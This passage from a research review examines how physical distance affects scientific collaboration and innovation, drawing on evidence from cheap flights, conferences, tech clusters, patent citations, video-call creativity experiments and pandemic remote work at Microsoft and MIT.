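| More than 2,000 miles apart | 178 | +148% |

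Catalini and colleagues conclude that cheap travel is especially useful to strong scientists who lack equally strong colleagues nearby. This is encouraging for talented people far from the centre of a field, but the measure compares scientists only with their own departments. The best chemist at a leading university counts as more productive than their colleagues, even if those colleagues are excellent.

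When cheap flights linked two researchers who were both more productive than their colleagues, they wrote about half as many papers with less productive people in their own departments. Pairs of men increased their joint work by about 80%, while pairs that included a woman hardly increased theirs. This difference is significant only at the 10% level. Catalini and colleagues suggest that women may have had less freedom to travel.

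To explain which projects should benefit, they use a simple model. A scientist with an idea can work with someone local, or look further away for a better match and travel to meet them. With a distant partner, the best amount of travel is

t = (pq)² / (8αβ)

where q is the quality of the idea, p is the chance of success with that partner, α is the cost of effort and β is the cost of travel. The value of t runs from 0, when the two never meet, to 1, when they can meet as easily as local colleagues. Halving the cost of travel doubles the amount that is worth doing, and doubling the quality of the idea quadruples it, as long as t stays below 1. Cheaper flights should therefore help most with good ideas and well-matched partners. The model also predicts larger benefits for novel projects, on the assumption that these depend more on finding exactly the right person.

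The evidence on novelty comes mainly from a larger set of papers in chemistry and related fields, which Catalini and colleagues grouped by pairs of cities. After Southwest arrived, joint papers between two cities increased by 23%. Papers with new keywords increased by 44%, and papers on topics that were just becoming popular increased by 26%. The 44% increase suggests that the work became more novel on average, while the 26% increase may mostly reflect the larger number of papers. The evidence of greater novelty is weaker for the pairs of chemists, whose papers showed no increase in keywords that were new to a particular subfield.

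In a separate comparison, papers that chemists wrote with professors elsewhere received about 7% more citations than papers the same chemists wrote with local professors. For mathematicians, the advantage was more than 20%. This advantage may come from choosing better partners rather than from distance itself, since teams in Chen and colleagues' study lost citations after their members moved apart.

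### Meetings that last hours or days

A short meeting costs much less than moving a laboratory, and the cleanest evidence of how much one can achieve comes from an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues at Harvard Medical School. In early 2012, the school offered grants of $50,000 for new uses of medical imaging and required applicants to attend one of three evening events. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to rooms of around 30 to 40, where they spent 90 minutes discussing posters of each other's ideas. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details from every room.

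Of the pairs who had shared a room, 0.28% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of those who had been in different rooms. Sharing a room therefore led to about 12 extra joint applications for every 10,000 pairs, an increase of 75%. The result is on the edge of statistical significance, but the random assignment rules out selection. Everyone got the booklet, so the difference must come from something that happened in the room and not simply from learning that the other person existed. It's striking that these people had so much trouble finding each other, since they worked for the same university system in the same metropolitan area.

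*Engineering serendipity* followed 306 of the participants for six years and found no overall increase in joint papers among pairs who had shared a room. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of up to about two thirds, so the sessions may have had a lasting effect that the study could not detect.

Pairs whose fields partly overlapped gained more joint papers from meeting than pairs from the same clinical field did. Talking led the partly overlapping pairs to write an estimated 1.2 more papers together, but the confidence interval includes zero and fewer than 2% of pairs were in this group. Pairs from the same field wrote about one fewer paper together if they talked, and cited each other less, perhaps because they discovered that they were competitors. People in the same field had been the most likely to apply for a grant together after meeting, but the sessions don't seem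 to have given them more joint papers in the long run.

People also learned from each other without becoming co-authors. Electronic badges recorded who had talked face to face for at least a minute. When two people's earlier research overlapped moderately, talking nearly doubled the share of their later topics that one picked up from the other, from 4.1% to 7.7%.

Studies of real conferences, including two described by Catalini and colleagues, mostly find that meetings help. Chai and Freeman (2018) compared people who attended a Gordon conference, one of a series of scientific meetings, with similar researchers who did not. Attendees were later more likely to work with other participants and be cited by them, especially if they were new to the community. However, people who attend may already be keener to collaborate. Campos, de Leon and McQuillin (2018) avoided this problem by studying a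 large political science conference that was cancelled in 2012 because of Hurricane Isaac. They found that people who would have met there became less likely to write papers together. Since the storm had nothing to do with anyone's research plans, this is good evidence that conferences create some collaborations that would not otherwise happen.

Organisers can also influence who talks to whom. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) examined conferences that assigned participants to interact with particular people. Those who formed new collaborations had interacted 63% more than those who didn't, and assigning people to interact more raised their odds of collaborating more than eightfold. (If the chance had been 5%, eight times the odds would make it about 30%.)

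This is far larger than the effect at Harvard, but the settings may be very different. At the Scialog conferences, participants form teams of two to four and submit proposals before they leave, according to *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026). Between 17% and 33% of the proposals get funding. People who have a few days to find a partner will naturally choose from those they have just talked to, and we can't tell from that how many of the partnerships would have formed without the deadline, or how many last.

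Collins goes further and claims that a long series of meetings can pass on tacit knowledge as well as introduce people. The example is gravitational-wave physicists, who met a few times a year, which is very different from a single evening poster session. Collins thinks meetings may matter less in "hypernormal" fields such as molecular biology, where people have learned the standard practices by the end of their doctorates.

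The physicists' success shows that a scattered community can make a major discovery. There is no similar community that met less often or worked in one place to compare them with, so we can't tell whether the meetings were the reason, or whether they worked as well as sharing a building would have. The field may also have been unusually well suited to working at a distance, because its members shared a clear goal for decades.

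### Starting a collaboration and continuing one

Clancy's *Proximity*, an article in a newsletter on innovation research, suggests that many of these results make sense if being close matters a lot for forming a relationship but much less for keeping it productive. At Jussieu, new neighbours started working together, and separation did not clearly stop them. If Clancy is right, researchers could live far apart without losing much, as long as they had some way to meet first.

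Clancy supports this with studies of much longer moves than those across a campus. Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) found that after an inventor moved to another city, inventors in the old city cited the mover's new patents more often than inventors in other, equally distant cities did. About 80% of the extra citations came from former co-inventors or people at the mover's former employer. The effect was stronger between different fields of technology, where people would be less likely to hear of each other's work through ordinary channels.

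Head, Li and Minondo (2019) found something similar in mathematics. Mathematicians cite people who live nearby more often, but accounting for social ties, such as having worked in the same department, removes about half of this effect, and all of it in data from the early 2000s onwards. Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff (2015) examined 126,000 papers in three fields of science and found that most co-authors had first met while near each other, usually as colleagues or adviser and student.

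These studies are good evidence that relationships survive a move. But citing a former colleague is much easier than developing a new idea with them, and the fact that most co-authors met locally doesn't show how well they worked together after they moved apart.

The Southwest study provides some evidence against Clancy's view. Joint papers increased by 124% for pairs who published together both before and after the flights began, compared with 51% for all other pairs. If distance mainly prevented people from meeting, cheap flights should have helped new partnerships most. Existing partners apparently had more to do together than they could manage by phone and email. Catalini and colleagues' model also explains the benefits of cheap travel without assuming that it makes partners easier to find, since scientists in the model already know who their possible partners are.

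This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 66 pairs published together both before and after the flights began, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The way the groups are defined also exaggerates the effect on existing partners. A pair had to publish together again afterward to be in the first group, so any partners who stopped working together are in the second group and lower its average.

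The results on quality are stronger evidence against the idea that distance stops mattering once people know each other. After separation, the Jussieu laboratories produced fewer highly cited joint papers, even though they were still on the same campus. Chen and colleagues also found an average loss after teams split up. In both cases, the people already knew each other, so the difficulty of finding collaborators can't explain the decline.

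Distance therefore seems mainly to reduce the number of collaborations, by keeping people from meeting, and to do some harm to the quality of their work afterwards. A single introduction would address only the first problem. Regular visits might help with the second, and the response of existing partners to cheap flights suggests they do. But the loss of highly cited papers at Jussieu occurred between people who could have met whenever they wanted, which suggests that scheduled meetings may not fully replace the unplanned conversations of people who share a building.

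## What inventors gain from a large local cluster

The evidence from the Paris laboratories and the chemists concerns distance between possible collaborators. But even an on-site team can miss spillovers from other organisations. Economists usually study these spillovers using patents, which record each inventor's address, employer and the earlier patents they built on. Inventors in large clusters patent more, but it is now much less certain that the cluster is the reason.

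### Patents and cluster size

Inventors crowd together even though the places they choose are expensive. According to *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), the ten largest US clusters contain 69% of inventors in computer science and 77% in semiconductors. Moretti studied what inventors gain from this using US patents filed between 1971 and 2007. He defined a cluster as everyone patenting in one of five broad fields in one of 179 areas, and measured its size as its share of the field's inventors nationwide. The areas are large enough that members of a cluster may live a long drive apart. The one around San Francisco, for example, runs from Santa Rosa to San Jose.

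Moretti focused on 109,846 "top" inventors, the 10% with the most patents over the period. He used fixed effects to compare each inventor with themselves as the size of their cluster changed, either because they moved or because the cluster grew or shrank. He also controlled for anything that affected a whole city in a given year, or a whole field.

The resulting elasticity was about 0.066, which means that when cluster size is multiplied by k, an inventor's yearly patents are multiplied by k to the power 0.066:

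- For a cluster twice as large, 2^0.066 = 1.047, or about 5% more patents.
- For a cluster ten times as large, 10^0.066 = 1.164, or about 16% more.

The average inventor in the sample produced 1.08 patents a year, with credit for joint patents divided equally. Doubling the size of the cluster would therefore add about 0.05 patents a year, or one every 20 years. But in computer science, the Bay Area had 866 times as many inventors as Gainesville, Florida, the median cluster. If the formula holds over such a wide gap, an inventor who moved from Gainesville to the Bay Area would produce 56% more patents.

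One large employer can account for much of a cluster. Moretti estimated that Microsoft's presence in Seattle made computer scientists at other companies there about 8% more productive. The average firm in the average city raised productivity at other local companies by only 0.3%.

### Does the cluster cause the extra patents?

Moretti looked at inventors' output in the five years on either side of each move and found no clear rise beforehand, an immediate jump in the year of the move, and a gain that mostly lasted. Inventor fixed effects don't rule out that companies in large clusters are good at hiring people who are about to do their best work, but if that explained the result, output should have started to rise before the move.

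In July 2026 the American Economic Review, which had published the original study, published a critical comment on it under the same title (Wiebe, 2026). Wiebe showed that this check did not use the changes in cluster size that came from moving. The term for the year of the move was based on cluster size in every year, so the jump largely repeated the overall correlation. Wiebe then tested whether inventors' output changed after a move in proportion to the change in cluster size, and found no effect.

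That might mean that clusters don't make inventors more productive, or that the data contain many false moves, which would hide a real effect. For example, Wiebe found that the original code removed suffixes from names, so Paul H. Hamisch Jr. and Paul H. Hamisch Sr. became one person. If two such people lived in different cities, they could look like one inventor who kept moving.

Moretti's other main check was meant to rule out local events, such as a subsidy for biotechnology firms, that might enlarge a cluster and raise its output at the same time. It was designed to use only growth that began elsewhere. For example, Microsoft had three computer science inventors in Boston in 1996. If it was expanding across the country, it would probably expand in Boston too, which would enlarge the cluster for other companies' inventors for reasons unrelated to Boston. But the data were not sorted by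 city, so the code sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of comparing the same city in successive years. With the error fixed, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

The correlation held up, with an elasticity of 0.059, after Wiebe repaired the data-cleaning code, which had produced a slightly different sample every time it ran. But we should read the 5% and 16% as differences associated with cluster size, not as what someone would gain by moving. Wiebe's advice on Moretti's paper is "don't update too much." In the blog post *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe recounts that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving commissioned the replication because Moretti's paper was the main evidence on technology clusters behind its housing policy funding.

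None of the ten problems Wiebe lists concerns the separate evidence from Rochester, New York. In 1996 Kodak employed about half of the city's inventors. Demand for film then collapsed as photography went digital, and by 2007 the city's cluster had shrunk by about half. Moretti followed inventors who were in Rochester in 1996 but did not work for Kodak or in photography. Their output fell by about a fifth relative to inventors elsewhere, even counting those who had left the city.

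This is a useful natural experiment, and the implied elasticity is two to four times the main estimate. But it covers only one city, so anything else that went wrong there over those 11 years would look like an effect of the shrinking cluster. Xerox, another large local employer, was also declining. Excluding its inventors made little difference to the result, but that doesn't remove the effect of its decline on everyone else.

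Even if the benefits are real, they may not reach most inventors. Wiebe found an elasticity of −0.035 for inventors outside the top tenth, meaning they patented slightly less in larger clusters. For the top tenth, the elasticity was 0.02 in the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.14 in the largest quarter. Doubling a small cluster would therefore be associated with about 1% more patents per top inventor, and doubling a large one with about 10% more. The doubts about cause apply to these figures too, and the top tenth was defined by how much people patented, which is also the outcome being measured.

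### Who cites whom

If neighbours learn from each other, they should also build on each other's inventions. Buzard, Carlino and colleagues (2019), in *Localized Knowledge Spillovers*, tested this around clusters of research laboratories in California and the north-eastern United States. They identified clusters as places where laboratories were more concentrated than the distribution of manufacturing jobs would predict. Many of the clusters were a few miles across.

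They started with patents granted in 1996 and 1997 to inventors living in a cluster, and found every patent up to 2006 that cited one of them. They excluded citations by the same inventor or company, since these involve no spillover between organisations. They then measured how often the citing inventor lived in the same cluster as the cited inventor.

A high share of local citations would not be enough to show that knowledge spreads locally. If most chip designers live in Silicon Valley, most patents that cite a Silicon Valley chip patent will come from there even if the designers never speak to each other. Buzard and colleagues therefore matched each citing patent with a control patent that did not cite the original, chosen at random from patents in the same technology class with application dates within six months of the citing patent's. They repeated the draw 999 times.

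In the north-eastern clusters that Buzard and colleagues identified at a 5-mile scale, 3.68% of citing patents came from the same cluster as the patent they cited, compared with 0.93% of control patents, a ratio of about four. The ratio was 2.6 for clusters at a 10-mile scale and about 2 in California. When they used whole metropolitan areas instead, the ratios were smaller in every case, which suggests the effect is strongest over a few miles. Still, more than 96% of the patents that cited work from the small north-eastern clusters came from outside the cluster.

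A citation is weak evidence that two people met, since an inventor can find a patent in a database. An inventor can also learn something important over lunch without citing anyone. Patent examiners add citations too, and they have no reason to know an inventor's neighbours. The citations they add still favour the same cluster, which suggests that contact does not explain the whole pattern. In the north-eastern 5-mile clusters, the ratio was 2.4 for citations added by examiners and 4.0 for those added by inventors. In California, the figures were 1.4 and 2.1.

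Buzard and colleagues treat examiners' citations as a sign of a patent's value. Neighbours may work on more similar problems than their technology class shows, in which case contact would explain only part of the local excess. But the results held up when each control also had to share a narrower subclass with the patent it was matched to.

*Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* (Giroud, Liu and Mueller, 2024) describes more direct evidence that meetings matter. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) used smartphone locations to identify face-to-face meetings between employees of different Silicon Valley firms, and found that the meetings led to significantly more citations between the firms.

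### Links between distant clusters

About 81% of US inventors work for a firm that also has inventors in another cluster. Giroud and colleagues reasoned that an inventor who picks up an idea from a neighbour in Boston can pass it on to colleagues in California by email or video call, so the California office would also benefit from the Boston cluster.

To test this, they combined patents with US Census Bureau records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2018. For each plant with inventors, they identified the distant cities where its parent company also had inventors, then counted the inventors in those cities who worked in the same field at other firms. They then compared plants in the same city, field and year with different parent companies. For example, two Silicon Valley plants might both work on semiconductors, but only one has a sister laboratory in Boston. If Boston's semiconductor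 cluster grows, the connected plant should do better relative to its neighbour.

The elasticity of patents per inventor was 0.021 for these connected clusters and 0.076 for a plant's own local cluster. Doubling the connected clusters is therefore associated with about 1.5% more patents per inventor, and doubling the local cluster with about 5.4% more. The local figure is close to Moretti's, but it is better suited to measuring distance from other organisations because Giroud and colleagues counted only people at other firms, while Moretti included an inventor's own colleagues.

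The benefit did not fade with distance. Excluding every connected cluster within 500 miles left the estimates much the same. Plants also directed a larger share of their citations to connected clusters as those clusters grew, which we would expect if knowledge was flowing through the company.

However, plants gained nothing from large clusters where their parent company had a factory but no inventors. Giroud and colleagues compare inventors to antennas, because it takes someone who understands the field to recognise which ideas are worth passing on. Once inventors had passed those ideas on, even plants with no inventors of their own became somewhat more productive.

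This is good evidence against the view that researchers must live in a cluster to benefit from it, but a thriving company may open laboratories in large clusters and become more productive everywhere at the same time. Comparing plants within one city and field doesn't rule this out, because the companies differ. Giroud and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the part of the connected clusters' growth that seemed to originate elsewhere, an approach similar to Moretti's, and got a similar result (0.023 instead of 0.021).

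Organisational links therefore seem to provide some of the benefits of being in a cluster, though apparently fewer than being there. A link between independent organisations might provide even fewer, because two organisations that merely keep in touch may lack two advantages that colleagues in one company have. Those colleagues can usually share unpublished results, and they gain when the other office succeeds.

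### More patents or better ones

None of this measures breakthroughs. If an inventor files 5% more patents and the extra ones are as good as the rest, major advances also rise by 5%. But if the extra patents are all minor, or companies file them only to use in lawsuits, major advances don't rise at all.

Moretti reported that patents from larger clusters were also cited more often. Wiebe traced this result mainly to how Moretti handled patents with no citations. Moretti used the logarithm of citation counts and, because zero has no logarithm, added 0.00001 to the counts first. This gave the difference between zero citations and one far more weight than the difference between one and two. With a method that treats the two differences equally, doubling the size of a cluster is associated with about 5% fewer citations per patent.

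That reversal is uncertain. Wiebe divided each patent's citations among its inventors, and patents from larger clusters tend to have more inventors, so part of the fall comes from dividing the citations among more people. In one version of the analysis, undoing the division shrinks the elasticity from −0.061 to −0.023, a value that could be due to chance. Wiebe's results are therefore evidence that patents from larger clusters are no better, but weaker evidence that they are worse.

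Buzard and colleagues found that patents from inside the clusters they studied were cited more than patents from the surrounding region. But they compared different inventors, so the difference may only show that stronger inventors live in clusters.

This research comes closest to testing for breakthroughs with a measure of importance based on the text of patents. A patent scores highly if later patents resemble it and earlier ones don't, which is close to what most people mean by a new direction. Wiebe found almost no relationship between this score and cluster size, using the same inventors and the full set of controls. The test covers only patented inventions, and more than 90% of the patents in Moretti's data came from private companies, so it can't show whether a large cluster helps people whose main results are papers.

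## Experiments on idea generation over video

Lin and colleagues think distance does the most harm while an idea is still vague. Researchers can't observe people having ideas in publication records, but they can do so on a small scale in experiments. In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (*Nature*, 2022), Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned pairs of people to work either in the same room or over video. Random assignment addresses selection effects, which most of the studies of papers and patents could not fully rule out.

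The experiments began before the pandemic, after managers reported trouble innovating with remote workers. Brucks suspected that the trouble came from coordinating large global teams rather than from video calls, according to a Guardian article reprinted by SHRM, a human resources association. Two people on a call have very little to coordinate, so an experiment with pairs mostly isolates the effect of the call.

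### The laboratory experiment

The 602 participants had five minutes to think of creative uses for a Frisbee or bubble wrap, and then one minute to choose their best idea. Axios' *The cost of Zoom* (2022) reports that judges scored the ideas for novelty and value. They rated knocking fruit out of a tree with a Frisbee as more creative than eating off the Frisbee, and sending Morse code with bubble wrap as more creative than protecting a baby with it.

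Pairs in the same room had more ideas than pairs on video. Collen and Lawler (2022), in *Videoconferencing hinders creativity, study finds*, put the difference at 14%, while Andrews (2022), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, gives 15% to 20%. The figures may differ because some include every idea and others only those that judges rated as creative. Either way, the gap is modest. If it was 15%, a pair on video who kept producing ideas at the same rate would catch up with 45 more seconds.

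### Engineers in five countries

Brucks and Levav then ran a similar experiment with 1,490 engineers who worked for a telecommunications company in Finland, Hungary, India, Israel and Portugal. They randomly paired the engineers and gave each pair about an hour to come up with ideas for new products, either in person or over Webex, a video-call program. Each pair then chose one idea to submit. The engineers had a reason to try hard, because the company might develop their ideas into business ventures.

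The pairs who met in person had about 15% more ideas than those on video, close to the laboratory result. The Los Angeles Times' *Study: Remote meetings aid focus, hurt creativity* (2022) puts the gap at about one idea per pair, or 17%, which implies roughly six ideas on video and seven in person. Outside experts also rated the in-person ideas as more creative. The results were similar in all five countries.

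Brucks and Levav left out a sixth site, in Poland, where the engineers met in a hotel conference room and many ignored the instructions. Excluding a site after the experiment can bias the result, but their reason doesn't depend on which pairs did better there.

### Choosing the best idea

Video did not clearly harm the pairs' choice of idea. In the laboratory, pairs on video chose slightly higher-scoring ideas than pairs in the same room. The engineers chose about equally good ideas in both settings, according to Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*.

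Brucks also told the Guardian that the in-person pairs' best idea was better than the video pairs' best. That can be true even if the ideas they chose were equally good, because pairs don't always choose their best one. For example, an in-person pair's best idea might score 5.0 and a video pair's best 4.7, while each pair chooses an idea that scores 4.5.

These results suggest that meeting over video does little or no harm to a team that can pursue only one idea and has to choose it straight away. Meeting in person would help more if the team kept its whole list of ideas and someone later recognised the best one. Researchers can often do this, since they have weeks to reconsider and colleagues to ask.

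Video may do more harm when the information needed for a choice is spread across the team. *Zooming in and Zoning out* (2023) used a "hidden profile" task, in which each person holds facts that the others lack and the team can find the right answer only by pooling them. Student teams had 30 minutes to decide which of three planets would best support a human colony. Teams that met in person were the most likely to solve it. However, the in-person teams took the course before the pandemic, and the Zoom teams took it in 2020–2021, when students had many other reasons to do badly. The study is therefore weaker evidence than Brucks and Levav's randomized experiment, though its task is closer to how a research team decides what to work on.

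### Does a screen narrow people's thinking?

Brucks and Levav argue that a video call keeps people's eyes on the screen, and that this narrow visual focus narrows their thinking. Someone who looks away during a call seems distracted or rude, whereas looking around is normal in a shared room.

To test this, they put the same objects in every laboratory room, including odd ones such as a bowl of lemons and a poster of a skeleton. They tracked where people looked and later asked what they remembered. People on video spent almost twice as much time looking at their partner, looked less at the room, and remembered fewer of the odd objects. Those who looked around more or remembered more tended to have more ideas. Andrews adds that the engineers who met in person produced ideas that differed more from one another, as we would expect if their thinking ranged more widely.

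The link between looking around and having ideas is only a correlation. Brucks and Levav randomly assigned who used video, but not who looked around the room. People who are relaxed or enjoying the task may look around more and think of more ideas. A better test would tell a random subset of the video pairs to look around the room.

Brucks recommends turning the camera off while generating ideas, but the support Scientific American describes is anecdotal and comes from Brucks's students, who said they felt freer. Jeremy Bailenson, who studies virtual interaction at Stanford, told Axios that people also move less on video and that keeping still hinders creativity. Turning the camera off lets people walk about as well as look around, so even a successful trial of audio calls would leave the reason unclear.

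Brucks and Levav also tested several other explanations. Brucks first expected people on video to feel less connected or be unsure whose turn it was to speak. But *Do zoom meetings kill creativity?* (Norton, 2022) reports that they talked just as much as people in the same room, responded to facial expressions similarly and trusted each other equally. Participants could not see themselves on the screen, so worrying about their own appearance can't explain the result.

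Everyday calls might be worse than the ones in the experiment, because people usually see themselves and connections sometimes fail. A later *Nature* paper by Brucks, Jacqueline Rifkin and Jeff Johnson, listed in Brucks's CV (Brucks, 2026), found that glitches in video calls make the other person seem uncanny and can harm "consequential life outcomes". People might therefore trust each other less on a bad connection, even if video doesn't reduce trust on a good one.

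### Pairs who met twice

Brucks and Levav observed each pair only once. Grund, Harbring and Klinkenberg (2024), in *An Experiment on Creativity in Virtual Teams*, had pairs work together in two sessions a week apart. In each session, the pairs listed unusual uses for four everyday objects, such as a brick or an umbrella, with eight minutes for each object. They worked either in a university computer room or from their own homes over Zoom. The experiment addressed the same question as Brucks and Levav's but used different methods.

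Grund and colleagues counted the valid ideas and calculated a quality score. A pair got one point for each category of use, such as sport or cooking, plus two points for each rare idea and four for each very rare one. They judged rarity against the answers of 154 earlier participants. The table shows the average quality scores for the pairs whose setting was assigned. The objects changed between sessions, so scores can be compared within a column but not across a row.

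| Setting | Pairs | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online both times | 24 | 93 | 98 |
| In person both times | 22 | 111 | 152 |
| In person, then online | 24 | 89 | 153 |
| Online, then in person | 21 | 113 | 162 |

(The paper also gives 109 in place of 89, but only 89 fits its totals.)

In the first session, the setting made no clear difference, with combined group averages of about 102 online and 100 in person. In the second session, pairs who had never met in person did far worse than everyone else. Pairs who worked online after meeting in person a week earlier scored as well as pairs in the same room both times. The number of valid ideas hardly differed, at 91 for the pairs who were always online and 96 to 100 for the others.

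This differs from what Brucks and Levav found. The pairs who moved online for the second session did not suffer, as they should have if looking at a screen were the main problem. The results fit better with the idea that meeting once in person helps people work together afterwards, as Rocco's experiment on trust also suggested. If so, distant researchers could benefit from meeting their collaborators even once.

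But relying on this result would be risky. All three comparisons are with the same 24 pairs, so if those pairs were unusual for some other reason, all three would be misleading. The people in them knew from the start that they would never meet their partner, which may have made them less motivated. A gap of more than 50% from a single meeting is also surprisingly large compared with the 15% in the earlier study. Grund and colleagues expected trust and liking to explain the benefit of meeting, but neither did.

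Another 62 people could choose where to work. Only 18 chose to work in person, and people who chose their setting did not perform significantly better than those who had no choice.

### Groups, text chat and virtual reality

An earlier experiment, reported in *Innovation and Communication Media in Virtual Teams* (Grözinger, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2020), found no significant difference between video and meeting in person. Groups of three had half an hour to illustrate words using simple shapes on a computer. One member could move the shapes, another could rotate them and the third could resize them, so nobody could do the task alone. Raters judged how recognisable and attractive the pictures were, and the groups earned more for unusual words.

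More than half of the groups that met in person or by video produced an "excellent" illustration, meaning one in the top half of all submissions, compared with only 32% of the groups limited to text chat. The in-person and video conditions had just 30 groups each, and their success rates differed by 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Brucks and Levav found.

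The result may even support their explanation. Everyone in this experiment, including the groups who shared a room, worked on a computer screen. If screens narrow people's thinking, they would have done so in both conditions and left little difference between the two. In the journal version, Grözinger and colleagues describe the task as highly visual and are more cautious about applying the finding to other work.

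The wider literature doesn't show a general loss of creativity either. Zeppelin University's *New Publication in the Journal of Organizational Behavior* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Matthias Sinnemann and Matthias Weiss of 132 samples, with a total of 7,004 teams. The meta-analysis found no significant overall relationship between innovation and how much teams were dispersed and relied on electronic communication. But the relationship depended on whether the task called for many ideas or one answer, and on whether the teams used text, audio or video. The overall result is therefore compatible with a loss in some kinds of work, such as brainstorming over video.

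How people run a call may matter more than whether they hold one. In *When Feedback Backfires*, some virtual teams saw a live display of how long each member had spoken, which was meant to balance the discussion. These teams had about 7 ideas on average, compared with about 12 for teams without the display, although the estimate of this difference is imprecise.

Virtual reality could help by surrounding people with a shared room, but there is little evidence that it leads to better ideas. *Virtual reality, face-to-face, and 2D video conferencing differently impact fatigue, creativity, flow* describes a preliminary study in which people in virtual reality filled more sticky notes with ideas than people on a video call, but the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Virtual reality can also help people focus by removing distractions, according to the paper.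 If Brucks and Levav are right, that focus could be a disadvantage, unless the virtual room contains something worth looking at.

In *Remote collaboration in virtual reality induces physiological synchrony comparable to face-to-face interaction*, people felt most together in person and least together on video. Virtual reality came in between, but was not significantly better than video. It isn't clear that feeling more together would help people produce more ideas, since the pairs Brucks and Levav studied felt equally connected in person and on video.

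### From an hour to a research project

In CORDIS's *Do virtual meetings kill creativity?*, Brucks argues that the effect is unlikely to fade as people get used to the software and their teams, because it also appeared among engineers doing complicated work. The engineers' results are reasonable evidence that the effect extends beyond the Frisbee task. But they met for only about an hour, which is weak evidence of what happens over months. Research ideas usually develop through many conversations, and between them people read, run experiments and can look away from the screen. The effect on groups larger than two is also unclear.

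Even if the loss persisted, its importance would depend on how much a team needs more ideas. If one idea in 1,000 leads to a breakthrough, six ideas give about a 0.6% chance of at least one and seven give about 0.7%, so the chance rises in proportion to the number of ideas. This assumes that the team can test them all. If Weitzman is right that the main limit on growth is the work of developing ideas, the team may not have time to test a seventh.

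For people in different cities, the alternative to a video call is often a flight or no conversation. Brian Uzzi, a professor of leadership at Northwestern University, told the Guardian that virtual meetings may still be more cost-effective if they are cheaper. Two distant researchers will probably have more ideas together by talking every week on video than by meeting once a year, even if each call is 15% less productive.

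## Remote work during and after the pandemic

The video experiments lasted a few hours at most. In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic sent whole companies and universities home for months, which let researchers study longer-term changes in people's contacts, ideas and training.

Lockdown was very different from ordinary remote collaboration. Many people were looking after children, could not get into their laboratories and could not visit anyone. Two researchers who choose to work together from different cities usually each have an office and local colleagues, and they can travel to meet. But most people who went home in 2020 already knew their colleagues, while members of a new remote team may not know each other. Many employers later moved to hybrid work. Hybrid colleagues in the same city can still see each other most weeks, so results about them may not apply to fully remote workers.

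### Contacts between groups at Microsoft

In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues studied how Microsoft's staff communicated before and after the company switched everyone to remote work. They used anonymised records for 61,182 US employees from December 2019 to June 2020.

To separate the effect of working from home from the pandemic's other effects, the study compared former office workers with employees who had worked from home all along. It assumed that any change in the long-standing home workers' behaviour came from the pandemic, and subtracted that change from the change among former office workers. For example, if former office workers cut the share of their time spent with other business groups from 20% to 14%, and long-standing home workers cut theirs from 20% to 19%, the estimated effect of working from home would be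 a fall of 5 percentage points, or a quarter of the original share.

The real effect was about that large. *The Future of Information Work*, a later article by the same researchers, put it at 26%. Employees also spent a 32% smaller share of their time with weak ties, which here means colleagues they dealt with less often. Links that bridge separate working groups are closer to the usual meaning of a weak tie. The number of these links fell by only 9%, but the share of time employees spent on them fell by 41%. Employees also added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones.

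The comparison assumes that the pandemic affected both groups equally, which may not be true. People who already worked from home probably had a desk and a routine there. Someone who suddenly had to work at the kitchen table may have had temporary difficulties, which would be included in the estimated effect of remote work. The data also end after about three months at home, so they can't show whether people later rebuilt their contacts.

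Yang and colleagues also found that many of the changes depended as much on whether a person's coworkers worked remotely as on whether the person did. Someone who goes back to a half-empty office would therefore recover only some of what they had lost.

### New contacts at MIT

Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of co-location on human communication networks*, analysed 18 months of email from 2,834 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), starting in late December 2019. The university halted in-person research on 23 March 2020.

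In the study, two people had a weak tie if they emailed each other on the same day and had no other email contact in common. When the campus closed, the number of weak ties on a typical weekday fell by about 6%, and the number of new ones fell by 39%. Most broad features of the network hardly changed. For example, the number of links between different research units did not fall significantly.

Carmody and colleagues then estimated that the researchers had lost a cumulative 5,110 weak ties by July 2021, or about 1.8 per researcher. They used weekend email to predict what weekday email would have looked like without the closure, since few people were on campus at weekends even before the pandemic. Some of the lost ties were between people who stayed in touch, because a tie no longer counted as weak once the two people had a contact in common. Most ties were lost this way in the first few months,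 and only later because people stopped emailing.

If chance meetings create weak ties, the closure should have reduced new weak ties most between researchers whose campus offices were near each other. The table shows the estimated change by distance between offices.

| Distance between offices | Change in new weak ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory | +1,765 | +1,682 to +1,843 |
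| Different laboratories, up to 150 metres apart | −588 | −738 to −440 |
| Different laboratories, 150 to 650 metres apart | −2,073 | −7,564 to +3,099 |
| Different laboratories, more than 650 metres apart | −138 | −956 to +740 |

The clear loss among nearby laboratories is good evidence that being on campus mattered, because problems such as childcare should not depend on how far apart two people's offices are. The loss also fits what Catalini found in Paris, where laboratories began to publish together after they became neighbours. The increase within laboratories is probably due to people emailing questions they used to ask aloud.

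But the table doesn't show that the harm was limited to neighbours. The estimate for laboratories at a medium distance is so uncertain that the loss there could have been much larger. It is uncertain partly because Carmody and colleagues had only about three months of email from before the closure.

MIT reopened in September 2021, and many laboratories adopted hybrid work with at most three days a week on campus. The number of weak ties rose more sharply than it had at the start of the previous autumn term, and a larger share of the new ones were between nearby laboratories. But the total number of new weak ties did not clearly recover. Large events were still rare, so we can't tell how much of the remaining shortfall came from hybrid work.

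Neither the Microsoft study nor the MIT study measured whether people had worse ideas as a result. People who make fewer new contacts should eventually encounter fewer unfamiliar ideas, but researchers who spend less time on distant acquaintances also have more time for their current projects.

### Suggestions at an IT company

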